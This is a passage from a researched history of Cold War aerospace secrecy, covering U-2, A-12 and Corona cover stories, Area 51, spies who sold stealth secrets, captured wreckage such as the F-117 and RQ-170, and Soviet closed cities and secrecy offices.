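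The CIA and Lockheed agreed to run the A-12 program the same way, but secret funding did not keep the price low. The expected cost per aircraft doubled from about $8 million to $16 million by late 1961, as engineers struggled with a much harder design.

Few members of Congress knew enough to ask about the U-2. In 1956 the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, told two senators about it, and on their advice he also told two members of the House. For the next four years, those four were the only members of Congress who officially knew. The House Armed Services Committee was first briefed on the plane after the Soviet Union had shot one down.

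### Suppliers and secret orders

Ordinary purchases could give the U-2 away. Johnson ordered altimeters that worked up to 80,000 feet from a company whose instruments only went up to 45,000. CIA security officers briefed a few of the company's officials and invented a story about experimental rocket planes. Shell developed a special fuel that would not boil away at high altitude. The fuel required ingredients that Shell also used in its Flit insect spray, so the company cut Flit production in 1955, causing a nationwide shortage.

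The CIA sometimes hid work by using less security. James Baker, the Harvard astronomer who designed the U-2's lenses, was also designing classified lenses for the Air Force and unclassified ones for the Smithsonian Institution. A CIA official told him to do the U-2 work in the open and not to classify his papers, reasoning that special precautions would attract attention and slow him down. Pedlow and Welzenbach judge that this worked very well.

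In messages, staff called the aircraft "articles" and the pilots "drivers" so that an intercepted cable would reveal little. Every air base in the continental United States held sealed orders in case a U-2 landed there unexpectedly. In April 1956 a U-2's engine failed near the Mississippi River, and the pilot glided more than 300 miles to an air base in New Mexico. The base commander had learned half an hour before the landing that an unusual aircraft was coming and that he must hide it in a hangar.

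### The choice of Groom Lake

In April 1955 Bissell, Johnson and an Air Force colonel flew over Nevada in a small plane, looking for somewhere to test the U-2. They noticed an old airstrip beside Groom Lake, a dry salt flat near the government's nuclear test site. Their pilot landed on the lakebed instead of the airstrip, which was lucky because the airstrip had turned to ankle-deep dust.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear site, agreed to add Groom Lake to its land. The addition appeared on maps as Area 51. Johnson called it Paradise Ranch to make it sound more attractive to his workers. The base was ready by July, and on August 1 a test pilot accidentally took off in the first U-2 during a high-speed taxi test.

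The base's location kept people away, but it also caused problems. Nuclear tests forced the CIA to evacuate the base in 1957. For security, workers and aircraft parts arrived mainly by air, and 14 people died when a transport plane from California hit a mountain in bad weather, according to the CIA's *Area 51 and the Accidental Test Flight* (2015).

The site was less well hidden than its reputation suggests. According to Richelson, the CIA's inspector general warned after a 1961 visit that outsiders could easily observe it, including from the air. Bissell agreed, and wanted to know why the government had still not removed people who held property around it.

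### A weather plane

The U-2 needed a cover story because people would see its long wings and odd landing gear once the CIA moved it from Nevada to bases in Europe. Bissell chose weather research. On May 7, 1956, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a civilian research agency, announced that the Air Force's weather service would use a Lockheed aircraft to study the jet stream, clouds and cosmic rays at up to 55,000 feet. The first CIA unit called itself the 1st Weather Reconnaissance Squadron, Provisional. The "Provisional" label was useful because provisional units did not have to report to higher headquarters.

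The Soviet government had good reason to doubt this story. In January and February 1956 the Air Force had released 516 camera balloons to drift across Eastern Europe, the Soviet Union and China, and had said they were for weather research too. The Soviets recovered many of them and, three months before NACA's announcement, displayed the cameras to the world's press in Moscow.

The United States also withheld information from its allies. The State Department told the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, that one U-2 was at a base in England when there were four. After Eden asked for a delay in the flights, the CIA moved the unit to Wiesbaden without notifying the West German authorities.

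### What the Soviet Union knew

Eisenhower worried that the flights might start a war. The CIA had long argued that Soviet radar might not detect the U-2. It based this on a 1952 study of Soviet radars from the Second World War and on 1955 tests with American radars, which turned out to be worse than the Soviet ones at detecting high-flying aircraft. The project's leaders took little notice when the agency's own scientific analysts concluded in May 1956 that the Soviets would detect the U-2, though the analysts doubted that the Soviets could track it consistently.

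*Archangel*, a history of the A-12 by the CIA's chief historian, reports that the Soviets tracked the U-2 from its first mission (Robarge, 2012). When Moscow protested in July 1956, Washington replied that no American military aircraft could have been responsible, which was literally true because the U-2 belonged to the CIA. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev did not press the matter hard in public, probably because he would have had to admit that his air defenses could not stop the flights.

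Secrecy therefore did little to hide the flights from Moscow, but it did hide how good the photographs were, and silence allowed both governments to avoid a confrontation. Secrecy kept more from the American public. In 1955 and 1956 newspapers and members of Congress warned that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in long-range bombers, partly because observers at a Soviet air show had counted more than 30 bombers when the same ten flew past several times. U-2 photographs soon gave Eisenhower strong evidence that the fear was exaggerated, but he could not publish that evidence without admitting how he had obtained it.

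The CIA also restricted access to the photographs within the agency by creating a new compartment for them. Pedlow and Welzenbach say this often limited what CIA analysts could do with them.

### The cover story collapses

In June 1956, before the first flight over the Soviet Union, Bissell met two of Eisenhower's scientific advisers, James Killian and Edwin Land, to discuss what to say if an aircraft was lost. Killian and Land thought the government should admit to the flights and explain that they guarded against a surprise attack. Bissell kept to the weather story. His staff drafted statements for several situations and planned to keep using the weather story even if the Soviets had captured the pilot.

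The plan seemed less reckless at the time because Dulles had assured the White House that a U-2 would almost certainly break up and that no pilot would survive. The CIA offered its pilots glass cyanide capsules in case they were captured and tortured, but most did not carry them.

On May 1, 1960, a missile brought down a U-2 deep inside the Soviet Union, and its pilot, Francis Gary Powers, parachuted to the ground alive. NASA, which had replaced NACA, announced that a weather plane had gone missing after its pilot reported trouble with his oxygen over Turkey. Khrushchev said his forces had shot down an American aircraft but kept quiet about Powers. Once the Americans had committed themselves to the weather story, he revealed that he had the pilot and much of the wreckage.

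Eisenhower then accepted responsibility and ended U-2 flights over the Soviet Union. A summit in Paris broke up in mid-May, and the Soviets put Powers on trial that August. Killian and Land's approach might not have saved the summit, since the Soviets objected to the flight itself, but it would have kept the president from being caught in a lie.

### Titanium, trucks and test flights

By then Lockheed was already building the A-12, which the CIA codenamed Oxcart. At full speed, air friction would heat most of its skin to between 500 and 600 degrees Fahrenheit, too hot for aluminum. Lockheed made over 90 percent of the airframe from a titanium alloy about half the weight of stainless steel.

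Titanium was scarce, and the largest known reserves were in the Soviet Union. Ben Rich of the Skunk Works wrote in his memoir that the CIA bought some there through third parties and dummy companies. The sellers saw an ordinary commercial order and did not know the metal was for an aircraft meant to spy on their country. Robarge repeats the story on Rich's authority. The secrecy was aimed at the Soviet government, which could have refused to sell.

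A finished A-12 was too secret to fly out of Burbank and too big for a cargo plane, so in February 1962 a truck carried the first one to Nevada in a crate 35 feet wide and 105 feet long. The trip took two days, and crews took down road signs and trimmed trees along the way. On a later trip, a Greyhound bus scraped the crate, and project managers quickly paid nearly $5,000 for the damage to avoid an insurance investigation.

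Flights were harder to hide. By the end of 1963 the A-12s had made 573 flights, most of them kept to about an hour, partly for security. But the aircraft needed 86 miles to turn at full speed, so it often left restricted airspace. North America's air defense command arranged for its radar stations not to report very fast aircraft. People under the flight paths complained about sonic booms, and reports of flying saucers rose and fell with the test schedule.

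In May 1963 Ken Collins, a CIA pilot, ejected from an A-12 after ice blocked the tube that measured its airspeed. The press was told that he had been flying an F-105, an ordinary Air Force jet. He was wearing a standard flight suit, which made the story easier to believe. The Air Force and CIA cleared the wreckage in two days and had witnesses sign secrecy agreements.

### Revealing one aircraft to protect another

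The Air Force was buying its own versions of the A-12, including an interceptor called the YF-12A. By late 1963 the CIA and the Air Force had spent $400 million on the aircraft and expected to need $300 million more. Defense officials worried that they could not openly account for the Air Force's share. They proposed revealing the interceptor to explain both the money and sightings of the aircraft without admitting to a spy plane. Killian and Land objected that this would help the Soviets find ways to counter the design, and President John Kennedy put off the decision.

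The case for disclosure was stronger by early 1964. Airline crews had seen the A-12 in flight. The editor of *Aviation Week* hinted that he knew about secret work at the Skunk Works and said he would not let a competitor publish first. A new Soviet radar could probably track the aircraft anyway.

On February 29, 1964, President Lyndon Johnson announced an experimental jet that could fly at more than 2,000 miles per hour. He called it the A-11. Kelly Johnson had suggested the name, which belonged to an earlier, rejected design. The president also said that the aircraft were at Edwards Air Force Base in California. None were, so the Air Force rushed two there from Nevada. The planes were still so hot that they set off the hangar's fire extinguishers when crews pushed them inside.

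In July Johnson revealed a second plane related to the A-12, the Air Force's SR-71 reconnaissance aircraft. The publicity helped conceal the A-12, which kept flying from Groom Lake. Johnson had also promised an attempt on the world speed record, and CIA officials fought to keep the A-12 out of it because spectators and record officials might notice how it differed from the planes already made public. A YF-12A set the record in May 1965.

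The disclosure revealed that a very fast jet existed but hid the CIA's version of it. It also gave the Soviets a fairly good idea of what such an aircraft could do, but this mattered less than Killian and Land had feared, because no president sent the A-12 over the Soviet Union. The A-12 flew 29 missions in East Asia, and the government retired it in 1968. The CIA's role was widely assumed by then but stayed classified for years.

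### Corona and the Discoverer satellites

A rocket launch is too loud and bright to deny, so the CIA and the Air Force gave Corona a cover story. Eisenhower approved the satellite program in early 1958. From 1959 the Air Force launched the satellites from the California coast under the name Discoverer and publicly described them as research into spaceflight and its effects on living things.

The cover story had to explain why the satellites sent capsules back to Earth. Corona's camera used ordinary film, which came down by parachute in a capsule that an aircraft would try to catch over the Pacific. A program to return animals from orbit would also need such a capsule. In June 1959 the Air Force put four mice aboard Discoverer 3, but the rocket failed and they died.

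None of the first twelve numbered launches produced a recovered capsule. Some rockets never reached orbit. On other flights the film broke in the vacuum of space, or the capsule came down in the wrong place. Reporters described these failures as setbacks for science. The cover story made the program look like expensive, failed research on mice, but it let officials keep trying without explaining their hurry.

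In August 1960 Navy divers recovered the capsule of Discoverer 13 from the ocean. It carried instruments and an American flag, which Eisenhower showed to the press. About a week later an Air Force plane caught Discoverer 14's capsule in the air. That capsule held film covering more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. The public heard about another successful recovery, and the pictures went into the Talent-Keyhole compartment.

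The Air Force dropped the Discoverer name in 1962 and stopped describing what its satellites did. The Soviet government was not fooled for long, and its diplomats complained about spying from space in the early 1960s. They largely stopped after the Soviet Union began flying its own photographic satellites in 1962. In a 1972 arms control treaty, the two governments promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means of verification," which included such satellites. President Jimmy Carter publicly confirmed in 1978 that the United States used them.

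By the 1970s, the Soviet government knew about American satellite photography, but the quality of the cameras was still worth protecting. Secrecy also spared Moscow the embarrassment of openly accepting American surveillance. These reasons justify secrecy better than the one given for the U-2's cover story, but they weaken with time. Corona's last mission flew in 1972, and President Bill Clinton did not declassify its photographs until February 1995, when he released more than 860,000 images from Corona and two related systems. Even the CIA's internal history of its spy planes, classified secret in 1992, could discuss satellites only in very general terms.

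### The long silence about Area 51

Satellites also made Groom Lake harder to hide. In April 1962 a CIA official suggested photographing the base with Corona to learn what a Soviet satellite might see there. In 1974 astronauts on the American space station Skylab accidentally photographed it, and officials argued over whether to release the picture. Soviet satellites had been able to take such photographs for years, so withholding this one mainly kept it from Americans.

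The CIA did not officially name the site until 2013. When it released its U-2 history in 2011, censors blacked out Groom Lake, although the history noted that unclassified maps showed the outline of Area 51. Robarge's book, published the next year, mentions only "a secluded facility in Nevada." In June 2013 the agency approved a fuller release in response to a request Richelson had made in 2005, and he published it that August. Two years later, the CIA's own website carried an account of the base's history.

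This silence had also harmed former workers. In 1994 a group of them, most of them anonymous, and the widows of two others sued. They alleged that the base had burned hazardous waste in open pits and that the fumes had caused skin, lung and other diseases, some of them fatal. The workers wanted to know what they had breathed so that doctors could treat them, and they wanted the government to obey its own waste laws. One suit was against defense officials, and another was against the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for failing to inspect the site.

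The government invoked the state secrets privilege, which allows it to withhold evidence from a court if disclosure would endanger national security. It had a real security argument, because chemical analysis of the waste could have revealed the ingredients of stealth coatings, which foreign governments still wanted to copy. But the workers needed the same evidence to prove their case.

The EPA inspected the base after the lawsuits began, and the law would normally have made its findings public. President Clinton exempted "the Air Force's operating location near Groom Lake" from any waste law that might require the release of classified information. The exemption prevented outsiders from checking what the base burned, but it did not permit unrestricted burning. President George W. Bush renewed it in 2003.

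A federal judge dismissed the workers' claims in 1996. In *Kasza v. Browner*, decided in January 1998, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the result, finding that the case against the Air Force could not go ahead without exposing state secrets. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal later that year, and no court ruled on whether the smoke had made the workers ill.

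## How did stealth technology reach other countries?

Other countries obtained American stealth secrets from engineers who sold them, aircraft that crashed on foreign soil and a drone that Iran recovered almost whole. People have also suspected theft when a foreign aircraft looked like an American one, but resemblance is much weaker evidence than a confession, a payment or wreckage.

Some of the knowledge was never secret. Soviet engineers had Pyotr Ufimtsev's published theory and followed the Western press. The National Interest's *Desperate for Intel, the Soviets Carefully Read One Western Reporter* quotes a 1988 CIA memo in which analysts found that one journalist, Bill Sweetman, accounted for 40 percent of the references to Western press reports in Soviet writing on stealth. The analysts judged that the Soviets probably understood the American programs well and had begun one of their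 own. The remaining secrets were mostly practical, such as the recipes for coatings, the designs of particular parts and measurements of how well a finished aircraft avoided detection.

### William Bell and the quiet radar

In the late 1970s William Bell, a radar engineer at Hughes Aircraft in California, became friends with a neighbor, Marian Zacharski. Zacharski worked for Polamco, a machinery company owned by the Polish government, and also collected secrets for Polish intelligence. Bell was short of money. Zacharski first had Bell show him a classified document to prove his credentials, according to a CIA report reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982). Bell then passed film of classified reports to Polish agents at meetings in the United States, Switzerland and Austria. The Poles paid him about $110,000 over three years.

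Bell worked on advanced radars and missiles, so he had legitimate access to much of what he sold. He passed on more than 20 reports, including one on the "quiet radar" for the B-1 and stealth bombers. An enemy can detect an ordinary radar's transmissions, so a stealth bomber needs a radar that is hard to detect. Other reports covered the F-15 fighter's radar, the Patriot missile and a submarine sonar. The sonar was far outside Bell's specialty, which suggests that Hughes enforced need-to-know loosely.

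A CIA source in Polish intelligence exposed him, according to a book excerpt published by CrimeReads. The CIA kept the details from the FBI, whose agents had watched the two men for 250 days and found hardly any evidence. They questioned Bell anyway on June 23, 1981, and told him they knew everything. He confessed that afternoon and handed over a notebook listing the documents the Poles had requested. He later wore a hidden recorder during a conversation with Zacharski and testified against him. The Christian Science Monitor's *Polish spy gets 'life' for spilling US secrets* reported that Zacharski received a life sentence and Bell eight years.

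The CIA claimed that Bell's reports would save Poland and the Soviet Union hundreds of millions of dollars in research. Three years later, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) estimated the Soviet Union's savings at several tens of millions of rubles and its technological gain at about five years. At the exchange rate used elsewhere in the document, 50 million rubles was about $140 million.

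Both estimates cover everything Bell sold, so they do not show how much the Soviets learned about stealth. Officials also had a reason to emphasize the damage. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, who had the CIA report distributed at the Pentagon, was campaigning for tighter controls on technology, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Convicted Spy Gave Polish Agent Details of Stealth, B1 Bombers and F15* (1982).

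### Thomas Cavanagh's Russian buyers

Thomas Cavanagh was an engineer at Northrop, the company developing the B-2 stealth bomber. In 1984 he called Soviet officials in the United States and offered to sell them stealth secrets. Time reported that the FBI intercepted the call and sent two Russian-speaking agents to pose as KGB officers.

Cavanagh met the agents three times that December at motels and a hotel around Los Angeles. At the second meeting he handed over manuals and blueprints he had carried out of the plant under his coat, according to the FBI's *The Spy Who Struck Out* (2004). He told them the information was worth billions of dollars. They paid him $25,000 and promised $30,000 more.

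The Soviet Union received nothing from Cavanagh, who pleaded guilty to two counts of espionage in March 1985. He told the judge that he had acted only because he needed money and that the documents would not have harmed the United States, according to *Engineer Enters Guilty Plea to Two Counts of Espionage*. But the federal prosecutor said the documents would have caused "great harm and injury," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Engineer Pleads Guilty to Espionage*. The judge sentenced Cavanagh to life in prison.

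Bell and Cavanagh both had money problems, which clearance investigators are supposed to look for. Cavanagh also got classified papers past his employer's security, and the FBI caught him because he contacted his buyers by telephone.

### Noshir Gowadia and the B-2's heat

A stealth bomber has to hide its heat as well as its radar echo, because some missiles home in on the infrared radiation from an aircraft's engines. Noshir Gowadia worked on this problem at Northrop, which he left in 1986. *United States v. Gowadia* (McKeown, 2014), the appeals court's opinion in his case, describes him as a lead engineer of the system that suppressed the B-2's infrared signature.

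Unlike Bell and Cavanagh, Gowadia sold secrets after he had lost his access. He continued to do classified work as a contractor until the government ended his clearance in 1997, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Hawaii Man Sentenced to 32 Years in Prison for Providing Defense Information*. But he kept classified papers and remembered how the systems worked. He then marketed his skills through his own consulting firm.

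In October 2002 Noshir Gowadia wrote to a Swiss defense official about his success in hiding the B-2's heat and offered to do the same for Swiss helicopters. He sent similar proposals to businesspeople in Israel and Germany. Between 2003 and 2005 he made six trips to China, where he designed an exhaust nozzle to make a cruise missile harder for heat-seeking missiles to find. China paid him at least $110,000.

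Noshir Gowadia's marketing attracted the attention of Air Force investigators, according to Air Force OSI's *OSI PJ key in Noshir Gowadia espionage case*. Customs inspections produced much of the early evidence. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order Denying Motion to Vacate, Set Aside, or Correct a Sentence* (2015) describes a shipping container Gowadia had sent to himself from Singapore. An X-ray showed an 18-inch stack of papers inside, which the FBI found concerned the B-2 and infrared technology. In 2004, border officers searched his bag and copied his laptop. The FBI later obtained two emails with an attachment containing secret special access material. When agents searched his house in October 2005, they found a document from which he had cut the word "secret."

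Over several days of interviews, Gowadia admitted that he had shared military secrets with China. At trial he took much of this back. He testified that the B-2 had not been built when he worked on it, so he could not have known its measured signature, and that he had made up figures to market himself. He also argued that the nozzle was his own idea, developed after he had been "read out" of classified programs. The judge let him dispute whether the information related to national defense, but not whether the government had been right to classify it. In August 2010 the jury convicted him on 14 counts and acquitted him on three. He received 32 years in prison.

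The jury's convictions for passing on B-2 secrets involved Switzerland, Israel and Germany. The secrets included the distance at which a heat-seeking missile can lock on to the bomber. The convictions involving China concerned the cruise missile nozzle and predictions of how the cruise missile would fare against an American air-to-air missile, not the B-2's design. But he admitted using knowledge from the B-2 in his work for China, so China may have learned something about the bomber indirectly.

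The nozzle's value is also uncertain. Gowadia argued that cruise missiles do not need one because they have small engines and fly low. But an F-15 pilot testified that he had trained to attack cruise missiles with heat-seeking weapons. His testimony makes it plausible that the design was useful, though it does not establish that China put it into service. The federal prosecutor in Hawaii said that the full damage might never be known.

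Hackers can steal technology without an insider's help. New Paradigms Forum's *Cyber Espionage and China’s Dream of National “Return”* lists American defense contractors among the targets of the Shady Rat hacking campaign.

### The F-117 over Serbia

On March 27, 1999, during NATO's bombing of Serbia, a missile battery near Belgrade shot down an F-117 using the S-125 system, a Soviet design from 1961. The pilot ejected, and American forces rescued him.

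Its commander, Zoltan Dani, received reports of takeoffs from spies outside the Italian air bases and of incoming raids from others near the Serbian border, according to The Aviationist's *25 Years Ago Today* (2024). The soldier who fired the missiles, Dragan Matić, said the battery detected the F-117 at 50 to 60 kilometers. The Aviationist's *Vega 31* (2014) adds that the crew kept the missile radar on for no more than 17 seconds so that NATO aircraft would not find it, and hit the plane at about 8 miles.

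A Serbian officer gave a further explanation to a Japanese defense attaché, who recounted it for NIDS, the Japanese defense ministry's research institute. The officer said the Serbs knew from earlier engagements that their radar could pick up an F-117 when it turned and released its bombs, so they waited for that moment and fired two missiles. This is consistent with the F-117's faceted design, because a turn or an open bomb bay changes the angles at which the aircraft reflects radar.

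The Pentagon attributed the loss to clever tactics and luck, according to the Associated Press (2011). The battery did not need stolen secrets to shoot the aircraft down, but the wreckage was then available to anyone who could reach it. It lay across farmland, and civilians took pieces home as souvenirs, some as big as a small car. Belgrade's aviation museum has the left wing, the cockpit canopy, the ejection seat and the pilot's helmet.

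The encyclopedia article *1999 F-117A shootdown* reports that the Yugoslav government announced it would give pieces of the downed aircraft to Russia, and that Russian officials later confirmed they had examined the wreckage. An American general predicted that such a transfer would have minimal effect.

The evidence for China is weaker. In January 2011, soon after China's J-20 stealth fighter first flew, Balkan military officials and other experts told the Associated Press that Chinese engineers had probably learned from the F-117 wreck. A Croatian admiral, Davor Domazet-Loso, claimed that Chinese agents had bought parts from local people. The Indonesian newspaper Kompas (2011) reported that a Chinese newspaper denied that China had used F-117 technology.

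The J-20 is a fast fighter with curved surfaces and looks nothing like the F-117. That does little to settle the matter, because Chinese engineers could have learned about the F-117's coating, or about the nonmetallic honeycomb in its wing edges, which did not reflect radar waves, without copying its shape. The claim that they did is plausible, but it rests on the word of officials and experts rather than on any part that investigators traced to China.

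### The helicopter tail at Abbottabad

On May 2, 2011, a modified American Black Hawk helicopter crashed during the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The raiders blew up most of it, but the tail survived outside the compound wall. Photographs showed an unfamiliar shape and a cover over the hub of the tail rotor. These pictures alone revealed that the United States had a stealthy Black Hawk, which its government had never acknowledged.

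Pakistan returned the wreckage about three weeks later. That August, American officials told newspapers that Pakistan had probably let Chinese engineers photograph the tail and take samples of its skin. Pakistan and China denied it. Pakistan had the opportunity, but the public evidence does not show whether Chinese engineers saw the tail or, if they did, what they learned.

### Iran's captured drone

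In December 2011, Iran obtained a largely intact RQ-170 reconnaissance drone operated by the CIA after it came down on Iranian territory. The drone had been flying from Kandahar in Afghanistan.

An Iranian engineer told *The Christian Science Monitor* that Iran had used electronic warfare to capture the drone. He said Iranian specialists "spoofed" its satellite navigation by sending false signals, so that it landed in the wrong place. American officials blamed a technical malfunction, according to NDTV's *The Beast Of Kandahar*. The Aviationist (2026) also considers it possible that the drone lost control and happened to land in Iran.

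The drone's condition does not settle the dispute, because an aircraft on autopilot might land fairly gently whether it was spoofed or malfunctioned. Iran had an obvious reason to claim a technical triumph, and the United States had one to deny it. Iran has not published evidence that would let outsiders confirm its spoofing claim, so a malfunction remains at least as likely.

The evidence of what Iran did next is much better. In February 2013 it released video recovered from the drone's camera system, which showed that its specialists could read some of the stored data. In May 2014 it displayed a copy, the Shahed 171 Simorgh, beside the original. It later built several related drones, some of which carry weapons.

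In February 2018 an Israeli helicopter shot down a drone that had entered Israeli airspace from Syria. Israeli officials called it a copy of the RQ-170. The Day's *The drone shot down by Israel was an Iranian copy* reports that outside experts studied footage of the attack and photographs of the wreckage, and agreed that the drone's shape strongly resembled the Saeqeh, an Iranian drone based on the RQ-170. Because Iran had the original RQ-170 and openly said it had copied it, the resemblance is good evidence that the drone was a copy. But photographs could not show whether Iran had reproduced the coating, the sensors or the software.

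The copies seem much less capable than the original. The War Zone's *Iran’s RQ-170 Clone Crashes Suspiciously On 10th Anniversary Of The Real One* judges that none comes close to it, although their long range and somewhat reduced radar echo still make them a threat. They have also seen little combat, though Ynet's *Iran’s ‘mini B-2’* mentions limited use against the Islamic State in Syria. The Aviationist reported that American strikes in Iran destroyed one of the copies in 2026.

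Brookings' *What Does the Downed U.S. Drone in Iran Mean for U.S. Security?* argued that capturing the drone was a propaganda victory for Iran but not a major military one. That was a fair assessment of the stealth technology, but it understated the value of the basic design, which Iran used to develop a family of drones.

### How much a fragment can teach

If a foreign laboratory obtained a piece of the F-117's skin the size of a dinner plate, chemists could identify its ingredients and measure its layers. Engineers could aim radio waves at it and record how much energy it absorbs at each frequency. Radar designers could use those measurements almost immediately to choose frequencies at which the coating works badly.

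Manufacturing the coating is harder. The sample does not show the temperatures and mixing methods used or the batches rejected, and workers must also apply the material evenly over a whole aircraft and seal the joints between panels. Even a perfect copy of the coating would do little to hide an aircraft with the wrong shape from radar.

An engine inlet has to hide the spinning blades at the front of the engine, which reflect radar strongly, and still deliver a smooth flow of air. A complete inlet would reveal its shape and materials, but a torn piece might show only part of a curve. An inlet is also designed for a particular engine, so a country with a different engine would have to rework the design.

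A flight-control system is probably the hardest of these to copy from wreckage. Investigators may recover the computers, sensors and motors, but much of the system's value is in the software that constantly adjusts the aircraft's control surfaces. A crash or fire can destroy that software. If it survives, engineers still have to work out what it does and adapt it to an aircraft with a different weight and shape.

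Aircraft were easier to copy when they were simpler. During the Second World War, American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East. Soviet engineers took one apart and copied it as the Tu-4, which flew in 1947, about three years after the first B-29 arrived. They had complete aircraft to work from, and the B-29 had no stealth coating or flight-control software.

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves much time or money. They note that Germany built a rival to Britain's advanced battleship, the *Dreadnought*, before the First World War, whereas China struggled with stealth fighters. In War on the Rocks, they add that tiny flaws can make a modern aircraft fail or expose it to enemy radar. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), they say that even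 a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter, and that China lagged in both engines and aerospace software at the time.

Their argument is strongest for countries that want to build an equal aircraft. A country that only wants to detect one can benefit from much less information, such as the absorption curve of a coating or a missile's lock-on range. Iran also showed that an inferior copy can be worth having.

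### How long rivals took

The dates on which countries fielded stealth aircraft suggest that stolen secrets and wreckage did not provide a quick shortcut.

| Aircraft | Country | First flight | Entered service |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| F-117 | United States | 1981 | 1983 |
| B-2 | United States | 1989 | 1997 |
| F-22 | United States | 1997 | 2005 |
| Su-57 | Russia | 2010 | 2020 |
| J-20 | China | 2011 | 2017 |

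China fielded a stealth fighter 34 years after the F-117 entered service, and Russia did so after 37 years. The F-22 is a fairer comparison because it is a fast fighter, like the Chinese and Russian aircraft. China was 12 years behind the F-22, and Russia was 15 years behind.

Secrecy explains only part of these delays. The collapse of the Soviet Union stalled Russian work on stealth, and China's early J-20s had to use Russian engines. The dates also don't show how much longer each country would have taken without foreign secrets. China has since moved faster, and in 2024 it publicly displayed a second stealth fighter, the J-35A.

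## How did the Soviet Union isolate its weapons designers?

The Soviet Union put its nuclear weapons designers in closed cities, fenced towns that outsiders could not enter and that did not appear on public maps. The designers' families lived there too, whereas the American pilots who flew the F-117 from a remote base went home to their families at weekends. Most missile and aircraft designers worked in or near Moscow and other large cities, where secrecy offices inside their institutes controlled what they could read, copy and say. Under Joseph Stalin, some of them worked as prisoners.

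### Cities without names

Ten closed cities formed the core of the nuclear weapons complex. Officials gave each one the name of a real city 50 to 100 kilometers away, followed by a postal number, according to *New Perspectives on Russia's Ten Secret Cities* (Bukharin, Cochran and Norris, 1999). Arzamas-16, for example, was 75 kilometers from Arzamas. The government did not acknowledge the cities until 1992.

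| Code name | Name today | Main weapons work |
|---|---|---|
| Arzamas-16 | Sarov | Warhead design and assembly |
| Chelyabinsk-70 | Snezhinsk | Warhead design |
| Chelyabinsk-65 | Ozersk | Plutonium |
| Tomsk-7 | Seversk | Plutonium and enriched uranium |
| Krasnoyarsk-26 | Zheleznogorsk | Plutonium |

Planners looked for sites for closed cities away from main roads and railways, often in forests or beside isolated lakes. At Krasnoyarsk-26 they put the reactors underground. Statisticians counted the residents of closed cities as if they lived elsewhere in the country (Lappo and Polian 2007, *Naoukograds, les villes interdites*). When Russia began publishing real figures, they showed that its 38 closed cities had more than 1.1 million people in 1995. About three quarters of these places belonged to the Ministry of Defense, including naval bases and missile ranges, but most of the people lived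 in the ten nuclear cities.

The closed cities where Soviet weapons designers worked were modeled partly on the Gulag, Stalin's system of labor camps. Siddiqi (2021) argues in *Atomized urbanism* that the cities adopted the camps' physical isolation and misleading official language.

### Life in Arzamas-16

The government founded Arzamas-16 on April 13, 1946, in and around an old monastery at Sarov, about 400 kilometers from Moscow. It housed KB-11, the country's first nuclear weapons design bureau. Some 10,000 prisoners built the early laboratories and housing. Officials then forced most of the prisoners to settle in the remote Far East so they could not tell anyone nearby what they had seen.

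In 1947 officials removed the name Sarov from all maps and documents, and they had sealed off the town by 1948. The restricted area covered about 232 square kilometers, of which the town took up 29. Interior ministry troops guarded a double fence around the whole area, and the nuclear sites inside had their own fences.

By 1999 about 83,000 people lived there. About 18,000 worked at the design institute and another 3,000 to 5,000 at the warhead factory, so most residents were workers' relatives or people who ran the shops, schools and other services. The government had to build and supply an entire town to isolate a much smaller number of weapons workers.

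Residents needed a pass to come and go, and in the early years most could leave only with special permission. An outsider who married a resident needed permission to move in. People who knew important secrets generally could not travel abroad.

The road sign at the entrance to Arzamas-16 just read "City." The history of the city's monastery was secret because it would have revealed where the city was. In the 1980s two young designers who had grown up there realized they knew almost nothing about their hometown and helped found a local history club. By then scientists in the city were making fun of the secrecy, since foreign satellites could photograph the place.

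In return, residents got good housing and a supply of food and consumer goods that Lappo and Polian compare to a capital city's. This mattered in a country with constant shortages. Leading scientists also received apartments in Moscow. Managers later promised young recruits Moscow apartments too, which suggests that many recruits did not want to stay in Arzamas-16 for life.

### First Departments

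Besides fences, the Soviet Union relied on First Departments, offices that controlled secrets inside workplaces, to keep scientists from losing documents or telling colleagues too much. In *The materiality of secrets*, Siddiqi (2023) traces their rules to a 47-page manual from March 1948. The manual required every enterprise in the country to have a secrecy office, which reported to the director but also dealt directly with the secret police, later called the KGB.

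The First Department kept secret papers behind barred windows and decided who could borrow them. Typists worked on secret documents in a separate room. At the end of the day they had to hand in the sheets of paper that protected the typewriter rollers, because these might carry an impression of the text.

The staff could become more concerned with keeping track of documents than with protecting the information in them. In September 1954 an engineer at NII-88, a missile institute near Moscow, found that two copies of a report on a guidance test were missing from his briefcase. A commission established that the report contained no secrets, although someone had stamped it secret. The institute kept searching and extended the hunt to at least three other institutes, but never found the copies.

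In 1969 a group of engineers came back from a machine tool exhibition in Paris and wrote a report of about 350 pages. Ordinary typists had already typed it when the First Department discovered a new order that made all reports on foreign trips secret. The department told the engineers to write out the whole report again by hand so that the typists who handled secret documents could retype it. After the head of the enterprise objected, the department agreed to stamp the back of every page instead.

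First Departments also sealed photocopiers before national holidays to stop anyone from secretly printing political material. When desktop computers arrived in the 1980s, staff sealed the printers but not the computers, because the computers did not use paper.

In *Accounting for Secrets*, Harrison (2013) compares this record-keeping to a tax on every piece of government business. The system for tracking secrets was itself secret, so officials had to track its paperwork too. Secrecy could also leave the country's leaders badly informed, which Harrison (2017) counts among its main drawbacks in *Secrecy and State Capacity*.

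### Prison design bureaus

The harshest form of isolation was the sharashka, a research laboratory or design bureau staffed by prisoners. The secret police ran most of these from the 1930s until the 1950s. They took scientists and engineers out of camps and prisons and gave them better food and living conditions than other prisoners in exchange for technical work.

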